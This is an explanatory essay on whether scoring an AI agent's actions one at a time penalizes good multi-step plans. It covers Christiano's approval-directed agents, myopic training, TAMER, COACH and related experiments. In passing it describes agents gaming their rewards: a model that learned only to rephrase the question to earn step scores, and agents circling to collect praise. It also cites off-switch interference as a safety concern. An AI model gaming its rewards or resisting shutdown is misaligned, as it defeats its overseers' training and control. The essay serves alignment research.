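# How rating an AI's actions one at a time can penalize good overall strategies

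## Actions, policies and approval: what is being rated

People often train AI systems by scoring either the finished work or each action along the way. The choice matters most for agents, AI systems that take many actions in a row, such as opening files and running commands, to complete one task. Scoring each action gives quick, detailed feedback, and some researchers think it is also safer. A suspected drawback is that it can penalize good plans, because some actions look poor in isolation and are useful only as part of a longer plan. An overseer (the person or model that gives the scores) who looks at one action at a time may mark such actions down, and training then discourages the plan along with the action.

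An agent has to fix a web shop's program, which charges the wrong tax on some orders. Its first action is to write and run a small test using an order whose correct tax is known. The agent expects the test to fail. The failure won't fix the program, but it will produce a record of which functions ran and where the result went wrong, which the agent can use to find the fault.

A reviewer who is shown only that first step sees a new file, an error message and a program that is as broken as before. Asked to rate the progress from 1 to 10, a reasonable person might say 3, while a programmer who always reproduces a bug before touching the code might say 8. They disagree because they imagine different continuations, and they can't tell from the step alone which rating is right.

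### The terms, on one bug

A *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does, or with what probability, in every situation it can meet. "Write a failing test, read the failure, then edit" is part of a policy. A *run* is one complete sequence of actions. *MONA* (2025), a paper on short-sighted training, ends one step and begins the next whenever the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to. Writing the test and running it therefore count as a single step if the agent sees nothing in between.

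A *reward* is a number that the agent receives at a step, and the *return* is the total over the run. Suppose the agent gets no reward until its final repair, then 1 if the repair is correct and 0 otherwise. A *discount factor*, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. The *action value*, written Q, is the expected return from taking an action now and following a stated policy afterwards.

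In an invented example, one agent tests first, submits its repair three steps later and is right 80% of the time. Another immediately edits the line most likely to contain the bug, submits two steps later and is right 50% of the time.

| Discount factor | Q of testing first | Q of editing at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing first has the higher value when the discount factor is above 0.625. Between zero and 0.625, the hasty edit has the higher value because its smaller chance of success comes a step sooner. At zero, the two actions have equal value.

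The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the current policy does on average in that situation. With no discounting, an agent that tests first half the time averages 0.65, so testing has an advantage of 0.15 and editing immediately has an advantage of −0.15. Once the agent always tests first, its average is 0.80 and the advantage of testing is zero. A reviewer who scores by advantage would then stop praising the test, even though it is as useful as before.

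The words "following a stated policy afterwards" matter because an action's value depends on what the agent does next. If the agent writes the test and then ignores the failure, its chance of success falls back to about 50% and the test wasted a step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for working out which actions deserve credit, warns against combining such cases into one number called "credit". A different continuation, or a different *horizon* (the number of future steps whose rewards count), defines a different quantity.

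Experiments with real coding agents support this. In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a simple agent that tries to reproduce a bug with a test before it edits anything. It fixed 74 of 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real faults in open-source Python projects. They then replaced the agent's own tests with those from each of three specialized test generators, which the agent used as targets to pass. It fixed 71, 71 and 73. In one case, the Django web framework displayed Chinese characters as escape codes on two kinds of page. The generated test covered only one kind, so the agent fixed that one, saw the test pass and submitted its repair without fixing the other.

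When a test fails, Guo and colleagues' own system runs it under a debugger and records where the failure seems to start and which values the program held along the way before editing the code. Averaged over five models, it fixed 59.4% of issues on the harder SWE-bench Pro, against 50.5% for the simple agent. Part of that gain came from writing several tests per bug report instead of one. To isolate the rest, Guo and colleagues kept the tests but removed the diagnosis, and the success rate on 50 issues dropped from 56% to 48%, a difference of only four issues, so the exact size means little. The drop came on issues where the test was itself faulty and would have failed even on a correctly repaired program, while success held steady on issues with a sound test. A reviewer would have good reason to mark down a faulty test, but the agent still benefited from studying how it failed.

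None of this shows that writing a test is a good first step in general. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined 5,000 runs by leading models of late 2025. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of tasks and fixed 71.8% of the issues, while MiniMax M2 wrote them on 98.6% and fixed 61.0%. This comparison proves little by itself because the models differ in other ways. But the researchers also prompted four models to write more tests or fewer, and the number of issues fixed changed by at most 13 out of 500, with no statistically significant change. These results cover only test files, and an agent can also inspect a program with a one-line command. Still, the reviewer who gave the failing test a 3 may have been right about some agents.

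### Where the scores come from

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the scores are based on people's judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic recipe into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's ratings. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes tasks whose answers a program can check. In its classic form, RLHF rates whole responses. Each response is both a single action and a whole run, so the tax-bug problem doesn't come up.

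When a model works as an agent, a typical run lasts from 10 to more than 100 turns, according to Zhang's survey, often with a single reward at the end. If the run fails because of one wrong command at turn 3, the dozens of sound actions after it receive the same penalty. Individual steps therefore need their own scores, and the survey counts 56 methods, published since January 2024, for deriving them. Such scores are hard to estimate from finished runs because, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaStep*, the return that follows a step also depends on later actions, the environment's responses and the length of the run. Their method gives a step's own estimate less weight when later randomness accounts for most of the variation in returns.

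*Myopic training* goes further and cuts the link between a step and everything after it. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action that maximizes

reward now + expected (discounted) reward later,

and myopic training keeps only the first term. Each action is reinforced by its own score and never by a later one. With the tax bug and a reward only at the end, a myopic learner would learn nothing about its first step, since that step earns zero whatever the agent does. Somebody has to supply a score for the step itself. This is *step-level approval*, and the reviewer with a choice between 3 and 8 now determines what the agent learns.

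### Christiano's approval-directed agent

In December 2014, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later helped develop RLHF, made a safety argument for steering an AI by approval of its individual actions. He imagined an agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this *approval-directed* behavior, as opposed to goal-directed behavior, where the agent picks whatever action it predicts will bring about some end.

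Christiano's main reason was that a fixed goal can be wrong. An agent built around a mistaken goal might never correct the mistake, and might have reason to hide it. An approval-directed agent has no such goal to protect. When something unforeseen happens, it does what the overseer would most approve of, which can include asking the overseer or fixing a flaw in its own design. The overseer also doesn't need to judge the entire future of the world at the start. Christiano proposed to begin with simple agents and simple overseers and improve both together.

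He also thought such agents would fail gracefully. Suppose Hugh feels apathetic and rates everything superficially. Arthur then works half-heartedly, and someone notices and fixes it. By contrast, a powerful goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal works against its users.

Approval-direction limits Arthur's foresight. He takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so his decisions can be no better than those of the weaker party. Christiano gave the example of chess, where Arthur should make good moves but an approval-directed Arthur makes moves that Hugh *thinks* are good. In a later essay, Christiano added that such agents have only as much foresight as their users, and that this is in some sense why they are robust. This makes it hard to remove the limit without also losing the safety.

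One early reader of the proposal doubted that people can approve of actions apart from the goals those actions serve. Suppose Arthur proposes to move his foot a little to the left. Hugh could think about this for hours and it would still mean nothing to him, even if it were Arthur's first step across the room to release a deadly virus. Christiano replied that Hugh does have to reason about how well an action serves his goals, and that Arthur has to predict the results of that reasoning. That is a fair answer, but it depends heavily on the action being "considered at length". If Hugh thinks about the failing test for an afternoon with Arthur's plan in front of him, he will see the point of it. But the score used in training comes from a contractor, who may not see the point with forty more steps to rate that morning.

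### Who works out the credit

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gave an early and clear account of the drawback of rating actions one at a time. The paper argued for a different approach, in which people judge outcomes and the learning algorithm works out how to reach them, and discussed myopic reinforcement learning as an alternative.

Leike and colleagues saw the appeal of myopic training. A myopic agent has no incentive to carry out long-term plans, and several of the behaviors that worry safety researchers, such as an agent interfering with its own off switch, might benefit the agent only after several steps. But under myopic training, the user has to solve the *credit assignment problem*, which is to work out which past actions produced an outcome, such as which moves won a game of Go. Leike and colleagues concluded that this limits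 the agent's "potential for ingenuity and thus performance" and also leaves the user responsible for avoiding long-term harm.

The burden on the user depends on the task. Leike and colleagues write that someone could use TAMER or COACH, which train an agent from a person's feedback on its actions, to teach a simulated body to do a backflip without being able to do one. Elsewhere in the same paper, they write that this kind of feedback requires the user to know how to produce nearly optimal behavior. The two statements are consistent if a person can know how to do something without being able to do it, as a gymnastics coach with bad knees knows the right push-off. Nobody had that knowledge about move 37 in the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Leike and colleagues describe it as a move no human would have recommended, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. If training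 had depended on human approval of each move, raters would probably have scored move 37 badly.

They thought the approach might be enough for tasks where people can assign credit fairly easily, and useful as a component of more capable training schemes.

### Four kinds of action at risk

Four kinds of action are natural suspects for this treatment.

- *Exploration* is acting in order to learn something, as the agent does with its failing test.
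- *Sacrifice* is accepting a loss now for a larger gain later, as when the agent tears out a tangled tax module and leaves the shop's program unable to run for the next ten steps.
- *Randomization* is letting chance decide, as when the agent picks orders to audit by lot so that nobody can predict which ones it will check.
- *Hedging* is choosing an option that does tolerably in every likely case and may be the best in none, such as a detour around a bridge that might collapse, a case Christiano himself raised.

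Step-by-step scoring does not necessarily penalize all four, because the score for one action can take account of everything that follows from it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval (2020)* treats approval as a judgment of an action's overall desirability. Since that judgment already covers the consequences, the agent should take the action with the highest expected approval at each step. If the reviewer of the tax bug gives the test 0.8 and the hasty edit 0.5, even an agent that considers only its next score will write the test.

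The bias therefore depends on the overseer and the rating form, and has to be tested for in each case. It appears when the score reflects something other than the action's value, such as visible progress or the reviewer's guess about what some other agent would do next. Reviewers can also overrate actions. A reviewer who has learned that good programmers reproduce bugs first might give an 8 to every failing test, even when the agent never reads the output. Training would then produce an agent that writes many tests without fixing more bugs.

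## Deciding what a score on one action should stand for

An overseer needs to know what a rating should measure to avoid marking useful steps down or praising useless ones. Under Christiano's rule, Hugh should rate one action higher than another if he expects it to have better consequences. Christiano also claimed that, if Hugh is coherent, a series of steps he rates highly amounts to overall behavior he would approve of, just as steps that each maximize some quantity produce behavior that maximizes it.

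Whether this is true depends on what "coherent" means, and a game with two choices shows why. An agent can *take* 1 point, which ends the run, or *invest*, which loses 1 point and leads to a second choice. There it can *collect* 5 points or *stop* and gain nothing, and either one ends the run. Later points count as much as earlier ones. Investing and then collecting earns a net 4 points, the highest possible total.

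Suppose Hugh always prefers whichever action earns more points right away. He never contradicts himself, but Arthur takes the 1 point and misses the other 3. Suppose instead that Hugh approves of investing because he expects Arthur to collect afterwards. When Arthur reaches the second choice, Hugh feels cautious and approves of stopping. Arthur ends up with −1, the worst result in the game, after two steps that Hugh rated highly.

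So as well as having orderly preferences at each step, Hugh must rate each step by assuming a continuation that is both good and the one he will approve of when Arthur gets there. Christiano's claim is then correct, but it is nearly true by definition, because Hugh has already had to do the planning himself to produce the ratings.

The formal version has the same gap. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato and colleagues write δ(s, a) for a person's approval of action a in situation s, with a higher number for the action the person prefers. A policy is *approval-optimal* if, in every situation, no other policy has a higher expected approval:

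π* maximizes E[δ(s, a)] over all policies, for every situation s.

This puts no limit on what people approve of. If Hugh likes quick payoffs, taking the 1 point is approval-optimal. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume the user knows the environment well enough that choosing the most approved action at each step also maximizes the expected discounted return. This is Christiano's claim, which they don't try to prove.

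Their experiments tested a case where the assumption holds. In a simulated 3D world, small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large apple worth 10 sat behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Eating the large apple ended the run, so the best plan was to gather the small ones first. The approval scores came from a neural network that had already learned the task's action values from the true rewards. An agent trained only on these scores, with a discount factor of 0, averaged 13.7 points, compared with 14.8 for the agent whose values supplied the scores. Short-sighted training can evidently produce a plan with several stages if the scores already reflect that plan. This result doesn't show whether a person could supply such scores.

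### Four things a score can mean

In the take-or-invest game, suppose the agent currently collects in 20% of the runs where it gets the chance, and the overseer would collect in 60%. The scores depend on which continuation the overseer assumes.

| What the score stands for | Take | Invest | What the agent gains by choosing the top score in every situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 1 | −1 | The best next step, whatever follows |
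| Action value if the agent continues as it now does | 1 | 0 | One round of improvement on its current policy |
| Action value if the overseer took over | 1 | 2 | One round of improvement on the overseer's policy |
| Action value under the best continuation, written Q* | 1 | 4 | The best possible policy |

Let p be the probability that the agent, as it currently behaves, will collect after investing. If the overseer scores each action by what the agent would actually do next, investing scores −1 + 5p and taking scores 1, so the overseer will disapprove of investing until p exceeds 0.4.

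The score is accurate for the current agent. An agent that collects 20% of the time averages 0 points when it invests, so it would do better to take the 1 point. But training is about to change the agent, and the score can discourage the first half of a plan before the agent has learned the second half.

Scores based on the current policy are still useful, because acting on them never makes things worse. *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the standard argument. Write V(s) for the return the agent can expect from situation s under its old policy, and Q for the action values under that same policy. Now build a new policy that picks the action with the highest Q everywhere. Since V(s) is an average over the actions the old policy might take, the top action is at least as good:

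V(s) ≤ Q(s, new action) = expected reward now + γ × expected V(next situation),

where γ is the discount factor. The right-hand side is the value of following the new policy for one step and the old policy from then on. The same inequality applies to the next situation, so substituting it in gives the value of following the new policy for two steps, which again is no lower. Repeat this without end and the old policy disappears from the formula. What remains is the value of the new policy, and no substitution lowered it.

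If a round of this doesn't improve the policy in any situation, the policy is already optimal. With finitely many situations and actions, only finitely many policies choose one fixed action in each situation, so the rounds must end at an optimal policy.

Sometimes one round is enough. In the chapter's example, an agent on a 4-by-4 grid loses 1 point per move until it reaches one of two corners. An agent that moves at random needs between 14 and 22 moves on average, depending on where it starts. Choosing the best action according to the random agent's values gives a policy that needs at most 3. Values that assume poor play afterward can still rank the actions correctly, because an agent moving at random reaches a corner sooner on average if it starts closer to one. In take-or-invest the ranking is wrong, so one round isn't enough.

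### Situations the agent never visits

Suppose an agent always takes the 1 point and would always stop if it reached the second choice. An overseer scores the options at both choices by what this agent would go on to do. At the second choice, collecting scores 5 and stopping scores 0, so after the first round the agent would collect if it got there, but it still takes the 1 point. In the second round, the overseer assumes the agent will collect, so investing scores 4 and the agent switches to investing, which removes the trap.

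This works only because the overseer rated a choice that the agent never faced. In most training, the overseer rates only what the agent does. In that case it never rates collecting, so p stays at 0 and investing keeps scoring −1.

An agent that sometimes invests may still escape, but each low score makes it invest less often, which gives it fewer opportunities to learn to collect. An idealized policy-gradient learner shifts its probabilities a little at a time toward actions with higher scores (here, using a softmax policy with the same learning rate for both choices). If it starts by investing in 10% of runs and collecting 10% of the time, investing falls to about 1.2% of runs before p reaches 0.4 and the trend reverses. If it instead starts by collecting 5% of the time, investing falls to about one run in 3,700. These figures describe the average course of learning, and a real learner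 with a few thousand runs might never see the second choice again.

A simple remedy is to force some exploration. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual form, in which the agent picks a random action with some small probability and the highest-valued one otherwise. If that probability is 10%, the agent in the game invests in about one run in 20, however badly investing scores, so the overseer regularly rates the second choice. Once the agent has learned to collect there, p is 0.95 and investing scores 3.75.

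Asking the overseer about actions the agent didn't take is of limited help. Uesato and colleagues' decoupled method draws one action to carry out and another to ask about. Both belong to the agent's current situation, so in this game the overseer would be asked about investing but never about collecting. To get answers about collecting, the designer would have to start some runs at the second choice. Uesato and colleagues also point out that approval is harder to give for an action that nobody carried out, since the overseer has to imagine the result.

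### Whose continuation to assume

Scoring by Q* avoids the trap because investing scores 4 from the first day, so the overseer doesn't have to wait for the agent to improve. But few overseers know the best continuation. A natural substitute is to ask how things would go if the overseer took over.

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, turned this into a training method called AggreVaTe. The agent acts until a randomly chosen moment and tries some action. An expert then finishes the task, and the outcome from that point on determines the action's score. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) shows that an agent that always picks the best-scoring action does at least as well as the expert, and is optimal if the expert is, even though it looks only one step ahead. If the expert is mediocre, the agent gets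 only one round of improvement. An overseer who would stop at the second choice scores investing at −1 in every round, because the overseer's habits don't improve along with the agent's.

A different problem arises when the expert is much more skilled than the agent. Ross and Bagnell describe two roads to a goal, a short, narrow one between cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert can drive the narrow road safely, so turning onto it gets an excellent score. An agent that can't learn to drive that well still turns onto the narrow road and eventually goes over the edge, although it could have managed the safe one. Q* has the same weakness if "the best continuation" means the best that anyone could do. An agent that will never be able to collect loses 2 points every time it follows advice to invest.

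Scores based on an expert's chance of success can also fail to separate good steps from bad ones when the expert is too strong. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained language models on math problems and scored each reasoning step by how much it changed a second model's chance of finishing correctly. A very strong second model can solve the problem after a good step, a useless one or a mild blunder, so every step scores about zero. A very weak one fails after any step, so the scores are again about zero.

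Setlur and colleagues often used the original model as their second model, but gave it several attempts and kept the best. If a step leaves the model with success probability q, then K attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K when a reliable checker picks the winner. Suppose one step leaves a 10% chance and another leaves 30%. The gap is 20 percentage points with one attempt, 42 with four and only 3 with thirty-two. This fits their measurements. With a small model, four attempts gave better results than two or thirty-two when the scores guided a search through possible solutions. With their largest model, at 27 billion parameters, a 9-billion-parameter model was more useful for scoring steps than the large model itself.

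These scores supplemented the ordinary reward for a correct answer. Training on both raised accuracy by more than 7% over training on correct answers alone, and reached a given accuracy about six times faster. Using the agent's own advantages would have added nothing, because ordinary policy-gradient training already computes them from the final reward. A myopic learner receives no final reward, so even its own advantages would be new information.

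No single continuation seems right throughout training. Uesato and colleagues used scores close to Q* in their experiments but thought that scores should ideally follow the action values of the current policy, since those show how much a mistake will hurt this particular agent's results. The overseer would then have to change the scores as the agent learned, which people may find an unnatural way to judge. Scores based on the agent's own continuation are accurate but can keep it stuck with a poor strategy, which assuming the best continuation avoids, provided the agent can learn to follow through.

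### Adding up the scores

In the cases so far, each score trains only the action it rates. Many training methods instead add up the step scores over a run and reward the agent for the total. With these methods, even a perfectly accurate action value can mislead the agent.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove this with a two-step game. The first step gives no reward and leads to room B or room C. In B the agent can earn 1 or 0, and in C it can earn 2/3 or 1/2. The best plan is to go to B and earn 1. But the overseer scores each action by the reward earned if a policy that makes the worse choice in either room takes over afterward. Going to B then scores 0 and going to C scores 1/2. With the score for the best action in each room added, the route through B totals 1 and the route through C totals 7/6, so the agent goes to C and earns 2/3.

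The total is wrong because it counts the same future twice, once when the agent heads for the room and again when it acts there. Similar double counting probably explains an odd result from Setlur and colleagues. When they rewarded each step by a strong model's chance of success from that point, the trained model learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. Each rephrasing left the strong model just as likely to succeed, so each one earned a high score.

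Advantages don't have this problem. Jia and colleagues show that, whichever policy is used for scoring, the advantages over a run add up on average to the new policy's return minus the scoring policy's return. The scoring policy's return is constant, so maximizing the total also maximizes the true return. In their game, the routes' totals are 1 and 2/3, which ranks them correctly.

In take-or-invest, the effect of a scoring rule depends on whether the learner adds up the scores. Suppose each action is scored by its advantage under the policy of an agent that takes the 1 point and would stop at the second choice. Taking then scores 0, investing scores −2 and collecting scores 5. A learner that adds up the scores gets 3 for investing and collecting, which equals the improvement from 1 point to 4. A myopic learner counts only the −2 when it decides whether to invest, so it learns not to. A designer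 who borrows a scoring rule from one kind of training for the other should first check whether the new learner adds up the scores.

### How accurate the scores have to be

No overseer will know Q* exactly. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, work out what the errors can cost. If every score is within ε of Q*, an agent that always picks the highest score loses at most

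2ε / (1 − γ)

compared with the best policy. The reasoning is short. The agent prefers a worse action only if its score is at least as high as the best action's. One score can be too high by ε and the other too low by ε, so the worse action is truly worse by at most 2ε. The agent can make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted sum 2ε + 2εγ + 2εγ² + … comes to 2ε/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.9 the limit is 20ε, and with 0.99 it is 200ε. For a run of 100 steps without discounting, the same argument gives a limit of 2ε per step, or 200ε in total. If the scores estimate the final chance of success, an error of half a percentage point is then enough for the limit to allow total failure.

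That is the worst case, and most runs won't come close to it. An error causes harm only when it reverses the order of two actions. In take-or-invest, the true values are 4 for investing and 1 for taking, so the scores would have to be off by 1.5 each, in opposite directions, before the agent chose wrongly. Immediate reward undervalues investing by 5, which is more than enough to reverse the order.

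Still, a better analysis can't rule out the worst case, because Sun and colleagues constructed an example where an agent using estimates that are off by ε loses at least on the order of γε/(1 − γ). They reduced the possible loss to the order of γ^k ε/(1 − γ^k) by letting the agent optimize over the next k steps and using the expert's estimate only for what comes after. At a discount factor of 0.9, looking ten steps ahead instead of one reduces the loss from about 9ε to about half of ε. But this gives the agent back a ten-step horizon, which myopic training was supposed to remove.

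Singh and Yee also warn that an agent can fail at its task even when its loss is small. If the only goal lies far in the future and the discount factor is low, a policy that never reaches the goal may score almost as well as one that does, so its loss can stay within the bound.

### Where the scores fail

When step-level approval penalizes a good strategy, the cause may simply be that the overseer scores the wrong quantity. Overseers might score visible progress, for example, though what people actually have in mind when they give a score is an empirical question. Agreement with an expert can also be the wrong quantity. Ross and Bagnell imagine an agent that is learning to drive along a cliff and is penalized each time it departs from what the expert would do. The agent could score well by driving straight off the edge, because from then on the expert would simply go straight, which is easy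 to copy. Failures of this kind give the most reason for hope, since a different question or rating form may fix them.

Changing the question won't help if the overseer lacks the agent's information. Suppose collecting yields 5 points on good days and nothing on others. The agent has read a notice that today is a good day, but the overseer knows only that 30% of days are good. The overseer calculates that investing is worth −1 + 5 × 0.3 = 0.5, less than the 1 point from taking, and so disapproves of investing. The overseer is coherent and its calculation is correct, but the agent loses 3 points because the overseer gives the same score on good days and bad ones. Showing the overseer the notice would solve this if the agent can point to it and the overseer can tell that it is genuine.

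There are also tasks where no score on single actions is enough, however wise and well informed the overseer is. This can happen when the agent can't tell situations apart. For example, an agent without memory might see the same screen twice and need to click "next" the first time and "submit" the second. The same score for clicking "next" has to apply both times, even though the click is right only the first time. Giving the agent a memory would solve this problem, but where that is impossible, the best policy may be to choose at random.

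A score based on one action's consequences can also miss how other people respond to the policy. An audit of an honest order takes time and finds nothing, but the policy that any order may be audited deters people from placing fraudulent ones. The overseer won't see this benefit in the consequences of a single audit, because the policy would have deterred those people even if the agent had skipped that audit.

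Finally, the goal may not be a sum of rewards over steps. Some such goals are easy to convert into one. If an agent has to open each of five files at least once, it can keep a list of the files it has opened and receive its reward when the list is complete. But if a client wants results to vary little from one run to the next, an overseer has to rate the policy itself, because no single run shows how much results vary.

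## Finding out what human raters' scores actually mean

A designer can ask people for action values, but people may supply something else. Since 2009, researchers have had volunteers train agents by scoring actions as they happen, and have checked which interpretation of the scores produces an agent that does its task. The interpretation matters most for a myopic learner, which has only the score on each action to learn from.

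### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009) assumed in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before scoring it. If so, the score already accounts for those effects, and the agent has no reason to add later scores to it. Their method, TAMER, fits a model that predicts the trainer's score for any action in any situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted score. In effect, TAMER treats scores as action values and learns with a discount factor of 0.

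Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, pressing one key to approve of where a piece had landed and another to disapprove. By the third game, the agents cleared 66 lines on average. One program that learned without a trainer peaked at 50 lines, after 120 games. But programs that searched through many policies cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game after thousands of games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent play any better. TAMER's simple model of the scores may explain part of the gap between its agents and the programs that searched through policies, but Christiano's argument also predicts such a gap, since the agent makes the moves its overseer thinks are good.

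Nineteen other people trained agents on Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build enough momentum to climb out. A trainer who scored the car on visible progress would punish it for backing away from the goal. These trainers evidently didn't, because on average their agents did better than a conventional learner tuned for quick results. Over the first five attempts, their agents also beat a learner tuned for longer training, and they roughly matched it afterwards.

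The instructions probably helped. Knox and Stone's *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* shows that they told trainers with a background in AI to first drive the car themselves until they had a clear idea of a nearly optimal strategy. These trainers therefore had the whole plan in mind when they scored its parts, but the reviewer of the failing test in the tax bug may not.

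### Why praise can stop an agent from finishing

Agents usually learn by adding up future rewards. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), explained why doing the same with human scores often goes wrong. They looked at the scores from 46 people who had trained agents on Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers praised their agents more than they punished them, even though the agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

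Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can walk in a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step. If it never stops, the loop is worth

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99² + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50.

The agent could instead walk straight to the goal in five steps. The trainer gives each of these steps a 1, and then the run ends:

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9.

The trainer has scored every useful step twice as high as the average step in the loop, yet circling for ever is worth ten times as much as reaching the goal. To make reaching the goal worth more than circling, the trainer would have to score the last step at about 48. With the original scores, the direct route is worth more only if the discount factor is below about 0.87. With no discounting, the loop's total score is infinite, so no finite score for reaching the goal is high enough.

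Knox and Stone call such loops *positive circuits*. They took the score models from the 19 Mountain Car trainers and had a new agent maximize the predicted scores under various discount factors. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 did. The researchers watched five of the agents that used a factor of 1. All five went in circles and collected more predicted praise than agents that reached the goal.

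Those people had trained a myopic agent and might have scored a far-sighted one differently, so Knox and Stone ran a second experiment. They recruited 42 people online, and each trained a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each robot used one of five discount factors throughout, with 7 to 10 trainers per factor. Fewer robots learned the task as the factor increased. The difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 was clear despite the small groups, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not statistically significant.

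Some trainers adapted. With discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than praise, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. But for 35 of the 42 trainers, the final scores still contained at least one positive circuit, so a robot that maximized the undiscounted sum of those scores would never have reached the water.

Scoring every step negatively would make the robot hurry to the goal only if nothing else ends the run. If a pit is closer than the water, the robot can stop the negative scores sooner by falling in.

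### When looking further ahead did work

Part of the problem is that the run ends at the goal, so the agent is penalized for succeeding by losing all further praise. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), removed this penalty by sending the robot back to the start each time it found the water and letting it count the scores it would earn after restarting. In the example above, an agent that repeatedly walks to the goal then earns 1 at every step, which is worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 50 for the loop.

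Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, learns a model of the trainer's scores as TAMER does, but uses it to plan ahead. About 40 times per move, it updates its estimate of the future praise available from each cell of the maze. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports the results for 107 trainers. With a discount factor of 0.99, 19 of 23 people taught the robot to reach the water five times within 300 moves. That was the highest success rate of the five groups, although the groups with factors below 1 didn't differ significantly.

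For the robots that had learned the task, Knox and Stone then blocked the best route just before the water. Of the 19 far-sighted robots, trained with a factor of 0.99, nine found another way. None of the myopic robots, trained with factors of 0 or 0.7, did, because they had learned only the right move for each cell on the original route. This is a drawback of myopic training, since someone has to score the new route before the agent can learn it.

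VI-TAMER could plan across the whole maze because it had only 30 cells. In a larger task, an agent has to concentrate its planning on situations close to its current one. In Knox and Stone's test of a version that did this, the median robot took 250 moves to find the water for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. They suspect that praise was again the cause. Unexplored cells start with an estimated value of zero, while familiar cells gain value from the trainer's mostly positive scores, so the robot tends to stay where it has already been. Generous scoring can thus discourage exploration even when the trainer never marks down an exploratory step. For practical use at the time, Knox and Stone recommended myopic learning.

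### The same step can earn praise or punishment

TAMER assumes that a trainer's score depends on the situation and the action but not on how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog. People had to teach it to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. They scored each step on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous reward).

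The researchers had programmed the dog's behavior in advance. On the first two walks, one group saw a bad dog that went straight through the green squares, another saw an adequate dog that avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a third saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. On the third walk, every dog took the long route, so all three groups scored the same first step from the same square.

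| Dog's behavior on the first two walks | Average score for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Adequate | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Scores varied a lot within each group, but those from the group that had seen the bad dog differed significantly from those of the other two. The step was better than the bad dog's earlier behavior but worse than the good dog's.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that human raters' scores are modeled well by the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than the agent's current average. When a dog takes the long route, the advantage is positive if the dog usually does worse and negative if it usually does better. The advantage also shrinks to zero as a good action becomes routine. This would explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, though they may have been tired.

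The fit isn't perfect. An adequate dog that takes its usual route does no better or worse than its average, so its advantage is zero, yet people gave it the lowest score. Perhaps they were losing patience with a dog that wasn't improving. They also can't have been comparing each step only with the best possible one, because the bad dog would then have earned a negative score too. People seem to use a mix of both standards, the dog's own average and the best possible step.

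The researchers built a learning method, COACH, around the advantage. A positive score makes an action more likely and a negative score makes it less likely, whatever the agent expected. TAMER instead treats each score as an estimate of what the action is worth, which caused a problem in a test on a small wheeled robot. Using TAMER, a trainer taught the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, with many quick button presses that added up to a large score. The trainer then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it with a single press. That press lowered the estimate for staying below the one for driving, so the robot drove forward. Under COACH, the same press would have made the robot more likely to stay still.

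COACH learned all five behaviors that the trainer tried to teach the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. The trainer was one of the researchers and used methods that suited COACH, so this is more a demonstration of COACH than a fair comparison.

If people score by advantage, they may also recreate the trap from the take-or-invest game, where investing scores badly until the agent has learned to collect.

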